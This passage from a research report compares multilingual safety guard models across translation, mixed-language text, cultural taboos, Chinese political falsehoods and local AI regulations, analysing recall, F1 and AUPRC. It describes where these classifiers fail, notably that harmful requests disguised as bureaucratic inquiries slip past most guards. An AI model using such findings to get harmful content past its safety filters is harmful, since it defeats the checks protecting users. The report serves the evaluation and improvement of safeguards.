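Translation seems to help in Hindi and Thai, where Llama Guard 3 is weakest, and to hurt in French and Spanish. But X-Guard and Llama Guard 3 also use different classifiers, so the table doesn't show how much of each difference is due to translation. Running Llama Guard 3 on the same responses with and without translation would isolate the effect of translation.

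The drops within X-Guard are easier to explain because its classifier only receives English text. The fall from 97.2% in English to 70.4% in French must therefore come from the steps before the classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. They report that, even after extra training, the translations needed more than three edits per word of the correct text. That is possible only if many translations were much longer than the original, for example because they repeated phrases. A better translator would probably avoid much of this, since X-Guard uses mBART-50, which dates from 2020.

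Subtler translation distortions are harder to detect. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that machine translation limits how well their guard recognizes slang and culturally specific harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that translation errors can change how toxic or dangerous a text is. For example, a translator might turn a coded insult into an ordinary phrase, and the guard would then correctly label the English text safe even though the original was harmful. Translation can also make the garbled replies that models sometimes write in African languages more coherent.

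### Conversations that mix languages

Many people mix languages, for instance by using English technical terms in a Hindi sentence. The available tests of mixed-language text cover requests rather than responses. On one set of harmful requests, Kumar and colleagues found that PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 fell from 94.1 in English to 88.6 when the requests mixed languages. The F1 of MD-Judge, which was trained on English, fell from 91.2 to 50.0, while that of Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80.

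Guards can score higher on mixed-language text than on text in a single foreign language. On Aegis, another safety test, PolyGuard-Qwen scored 87.9 in English, 83.0 on full translations and 85.1 on mixed-language versions. Llama Guard 3 scored 67.4, 62.2 and 66.9 respectively. The English words left in mixed text may help because they are familiar to the guard.

Translation can also help with requests that combine languages, if the system handles each language separately. On 100 such requests, in languages including Nepali, Arabic and Vietnamese, X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 62% correctly. The test was small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

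Lenin and colleagues note that each example in HaloGuard 2.0's training data uses only one language, so the guard is only partly prepared for responses that mix languages. A matched-pair test could include such responses by pairing a safe and a harmful answer to each request, with both answers switching languages at the same points.

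## Which kinds of harm are misjudged most

A guard that catches nearly all bomb-making instructions in Hindi but misses most Hindi insults could have the same overall score as one that is mediocre at both. Telling them apart requires measuring recall for each kind of harm in each language, which developers and researchers seldom do for responses. Most of the evidence comes instead from test sets devoted to one kind of content, such as political falsehoods or local taboos. Guards do very badly on several of these sets, but usually more because of the subject than the language.

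### Too few examples per category

PolyGuardPrompts has about 284 harmful responses per language. If they were spread evenly over the 14 harm categories in Llama Guard 3's taxonomy, each category would have about 20. A guard that caught 14 of those 20 would have a recall of 70%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.20

Its true recall in that category could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

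Comparing the same 20 responses in two languages helps a little, because only the responses where the guard's verdict changes matter. Suppose the guard catches 14 in English and 9 in Hindi, and the only changes are five new misses. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so even a 25-point drop in recall could be chance. A full table of 14 categories and 16 languages would contain 224 comparisons with English, and several would probably look significant even if language made no difference.

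Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 320 harmful responses in each category, or about 4,500 per language, which is 16 times as many as PolyGuardPrompts has. The general part of SEA-SafeguardBench has only 251 per language, and Tasawong and colleagues do not publish accuracy by harm category.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports by category how well its 4-billion-parameter guard identified the kind of harm in texts from English datasets that were already known to be unsafe. The guard did well on most categories except copyright, which had few examples. These results don't show which kinds of harm the guard misses, because a guard that labels fraud advice as violence has still flagged it as harmful.

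### Political falsehoods in Chinese

The Qwen Team also built an in-house set of 4,038 Chinese responses on politically sensitive topics, exactly half of them harmful. Its policy defines this category as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. The table compares response F1 on this set with F1 on a Chinese translation of XSTest, which covers more familiar dangers:

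| Guard | Political set | XSTest in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.0 | 87.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.9 | 82.1 |
| WildGuard | 17.7 | 83.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 17.5 | 78.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | 90.3 | 89.4 |

A guard that flagged every political response would score 67. Llama Guard 3 scored 28.0, which means it caught only 16% of the harmful responses if it flagged no safe ones, or 18% if it flagged a tenth of the safe ones. Under the same assumptions, WildGuard and ShieldGemma-9B caught about 10% to 11%.

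Poor comprehension of Chinese can't explain most of the guards' errors on the political set, since they do well on the Chinese XSTest responses. WildGuard's score drops about 11 points when XSTest is translated from English into Chinese, but it scores more than 65 points lower on the political set than on the Chinese XSTest.

A more likely reason is that the guards apply different policies. Llama Guard 3's categories include defamation and false information about elections, but a false account of a war or a famine might fit neither. None of ShieldGemma's six harm types covers political falsehoods in general. WildGuard's taxonomy does include misinformation, so a missing category can't fully explain its results. WildGuard may lack the information needed to identify the claims as false, or it may have learned a narrower definition of misinformation from its English examples.

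Qwen3Guard's results also suggest that a guard's policy affects its score. The smallest version, at 0.6 billion parameters, scores 89.4 on the political set, while the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scores 21.4. The Qwen Team wrote the policy, built the test and trained the guard to follow the policy, so we would expect a high score. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard drops from 90.3 in strict mode to 84.1 in loose mode, so it must be labeling some of the harmful political responses "controversial".

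The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether a claim about a government is false. Annotators may disagree about whether a claim is disinformation or legitimate criticism, and a company outside China might not want its guard to enforce the same judgments. The scores are for Chinese text only, so they don't measure how much of the failure is due to language. Running the guards on an English translation of the same responses would help separate the effect of language from that of the definition.

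### Local taboos in Southeast Asia

SEA-SafeguardBench allows that kind of comparison because the responses in its cultural part exist in both English and a local language. For each local taboo, Tasawong and colleagues generated requests for content that encourages the behavior, gives instructions for it, or misleadingly presents it as acceptable.

For example, the annotators called a request to explain how to violate Myanmar's alms-giving traditions obviously harmful, but Llama Guard 3 labeled it safe. The guard made the opposite error on a request for a newsletter saying that people may touch Buddhist monks without permission, labeling the request harmful when the annotators considered it fine. Both examples are requests, but a guard needs the same local knowledge to judge the responses.

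Averaged over 20 guards and chat models, the AUPRC scores for responses are:

| Content | English | Southeast Asian languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 83.0 | 77.7 | 5.3 |
| Cultural | 61.9 | 56.5 | 5.4 |

Tasawong and colleagues report that guard models score lower on cultural content than on general content, by 21.0 points in English and 21.2 in the Southeast Asian languages. The cultural part has a slightly smaller share of harmful responses, which explains about 4 points of the drop at most. Scores are about 5 points lower in a local language than in English on both kinds of content, so cultural content is much harder for these models but doesn't seem to widen the gap between languages.

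The results by country fit this pattern. The table gives Llama Guard 3's AUPRC on the English and local versions of the same responses. The second column gives the share of responses that annotators labeled harmful or sensitive, which is roughly the AUPRC that random scores would achieve.

| Country and language | Harmful or sensitive | English version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, Thai | 36% | 79.4 | 73.7 |
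| Malaysia, Malay | 52% | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Myanmar, Burmese | 47% | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| Singapore, Tamil | 48% | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 32% | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| Vietnam, Vietnamese | 27% | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Philippines, Tagalog | 26% | 47.2 | 51.1 |

The English scores alone range from 47 to 79. The mix of responses explains only part of this range, since Thailand and Indonesia have similar mixes but differ by 20 points. Burmese is the only language with a large loss compared with English, about 14 points, and Llama Guard 3 loses about 15 points in Burmese on general content too. In Malay, Vietnamese and Tagalog, the guard does slightly better than in English.

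At its usual threshold, Llama Guard 3 flags little of this material in any language. Its average F1 is 21.2 on the English versions and 21.8 on the local ones, which implies that it catches roughly an eighth of the harmful responses.

### Sensitive is not the same as harmful

Most responses counted as harmful in the cultural part are only sensitive, which inflates one published finding. Tasawong and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 mislabels more than 99% of conversations in which a safe request gets a harmful response. But they count sensitive requests as safe and sensitive responses as harmful, so this group includes conversations that are merely sensitive throughout. By their published counts, about 96% of the group's responses are only sensitive, so the result is weak evidence that the model fails to flag dangerous answers to innocent questions.

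Tasawong and colleagues also publish scores that exclude the sensitive cases, and language seems to matter more in these. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC is 57.6 in English and 43.6 in the local languages. Across the 18 models with such scores, the average AUPRC falls from about 43 in English to 33 in the local languages, twice the drop in the table of averages above.

But only about 86 clearly harmful responses remain across all seven countries, and Myanmar and Singapore have just four each, so missing a single response can change a country's score a great deal. Llama Guard 3's score falls by 41 points in Burmese and 24 in Tamil. Without those two languages, its average loss shrinks from 14 points to under 7, and the average loss for all 18 models shrinks from 10 to about 7. A change of language may therefore lower scores more for clear violations of local norms than for general content, but a much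 larger test would have to confirm this.

Tasawong and colleagues looked at the scores of three guard models and found that they tended to rate sensitive content as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Ideally, a guard would give sensitive responses middling scores, so that a developer could decide how cautious to be by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold can do little about responses with extreme scores.

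Telling a model to consider the local culture doesn't help much either. The chat models in the main test received a list of 14 harm categories that didn't include taboos or general misinformation, so they may have been applying the wrong policy. When Tasawong and colleagues added an instruction to take the country's culture into account, response AUPRC in the local languages rose by 0.6 points for GPT-4o, 0.9 for Llama 3.3, and 3.2 for a version of SEA-LION, which was trained extensively on Southeast Asian text. These gains are small compared with the 21-point drop from general to cultural content. The models probably don't know the local norms, and a one-line instruction can't supply that knowledge.

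### Familiar harms with local names

The cultural subset of the Nemotron test set seems to contradict these results. Joshi and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3's response F1, averaged over nine languages, is 60.2 on the cultural subset and 60.5 on the full set. Several other guards do better on the cultural subset. Separating English from the other eight languages gives a different picture:

| Guard | English: full set | English: cultural | Other eight: full set | Other eight: cultural |
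|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 78.1 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 80.9 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 86.8 |
| NVIDIA's English guard | 87.3 | 81.2 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| NVIDIA's multilingual guard | 86.4 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 95.1 |

In English, all six guards score 4 to 9 points lower on cultural content than on other content, but in the other languages they do at least as well on it. The difference probably comes from how Joshi and colleagues made the cultural subset, since guards are unlikely to handle Thai culture better than American culture.

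The jury of models dropped adapted samples when its label differed from the original, which removed many of the cases that are hard for models. The English samples needed no adaptation, so they didn't go through this filter. PolyGuard-Qwen and NVIDIA's English guard were on the jury, which gives them an advantage on the remaining samples.

The filter may have removed a lot of data. NVIDIA didn't report how many harmful responses the subset contains, but the F1 scores allow a rough estimate. One guard's Spanish F1 of 98.53 matches 67 harmful responses caught and two errors. The other scores are consistent with about 55 to 70 harmful responses in each of the eight languages and around 100 in English.

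"Cultural" also has a different meaning in each benchmark. Adapting a Nemotron sample changes its local details but not its intent. In the Indian adaptation, for example, a request for another joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. A guard can recognize ethnic mockery without knowing much about India. In SEA-SafeguardBench, the harm often lies in breaking a local norm, so a guard that doesn't know the norm has little basis for recognizing it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their adaptations are superficial and that a fixed taxonomy may miss harms specific to a culture.

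Language still affects some guards' scores on the Nemotron subset. Granite Guardian 3.1 scores 85.0 in Spanish and 53.2 in Thai, a gap twice as large as on the full set. The Spanish and Thai samples are few and refer to different cultures, so they may not be equally difficult.

### Breaches of local rules

For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao and colleagues collected 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI for 13 language settings, including the EU AI Act, Chinese measures on generative AI, Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles and Brazil's proposed AI law. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, article by article, then merged duplicates and grouped the rules into categories.

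Many of these rules concern the duties of companies that build or use AI, such as human oversight, record-keeping or labeling AI-generated content. For example, an assistant might explain how to deploy a hiring system without the legally required human review. That explanation could break a rule in the benchmark, but it resembles ordinary business advice and doesn't clearly fit any of Llama Guard's categories.

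The harmful and safe responses are also hard to tell apart by style. Zhao and colleagues generated the harmful ones by giving Qwen3-8B, a small chat model, harmful requests disguised as professional or bureaucratic inquiries. Its answers broke the rules without sounding malicious. The safe responses engage with the same requests, then steer toward a permitted alternative without openly refusing. GPT-5 produced a further 1,000 safe responses by rewriting harmful ones to obey the rule while keeping their length, tone and level of detail.

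The benchmark's requests help to show how much of the difficulty comes from this subtlety. The table gives recall across all languages:

| Guard | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the rule | 94% | 72% | 44% |
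| BabelGuard-7B, given the rule | 99% | 97% | 49% |

Llama Guard 3's recall falls from 34% on the plain requests to 3% on the disguised ones, even though both break the same rules. Gaps in its taxonomy therefore can't be the only reason for its misses. The guard relies heavily on wording that sounds harmful.

Giving a guard model the relevant rule helps a great deal but isn't enough. With the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard detects nearly all harmful plain requests but less than half of the harmful responses. BabelGuard-7B's recall falls from 97% on disguised requests to 49% on responses, perhaps partly because Zhao and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's requests but not its responses.

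The table pools all the languages, so it can't show an effect of language. Comparing languages that share a source wouldn't isolate that effect either. The German and Spanish settings, for example, both rely solely on the EU AI Act, but each has its own extracted rules and responses.

### Misinformation

Detecting false claims, unlike threats or slurs, requires factual knowledge. One request written for SEA-SafeguardBench was for a post claiming that Thailand's sky lantern festival does not disturb flights. The Thai annotators labeled it harmful, but Llama Guard 3 labeled it safe, even in English. The wording isn't suspicious, so a guard model with little knowledge of the festival has no basis for labeling the request harmful.

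Little evidence shows whether guards miss more false claims in non-English responses than in English ones. The Chinese political set consists largely of false claims, but this report has no English scores to compare it with. Tasawong and colleagues score misleading content in cultural responses together with encouragement and instructions, so their results don't show how well guards detect misleading content alone.

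A good test would pair true and false versions of the same claims and present each version in English and in the local language. If a guard missed false claims about Thailand equally often in both languages, it would probably need better knowledge of Thailand. If it caught them in English but not in Thai, its main problem would be with the Thai language.

### Where language itself makes a difference

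The best evidence that language itself makes guard models less accurate is for general harmful content, especially in Burmese, and for local taboos, where accuracy falls by about the same amount. In both cases, researchers compared the same responses in two languages. Both categories mix several kinds of harm, so the results don't show whether accuracy falls more for weapons advice, for example, than for sexual content or encouragement of self-harm.

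Guard models' accuracy on hate speech may be especially dependent on language. In the study by Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-8B missed far more hateful statements in Arabic and Hindi than in English. But it judged these statements as user requests, and nobody has yet shown that it misses hateful replies from an assistant as often.
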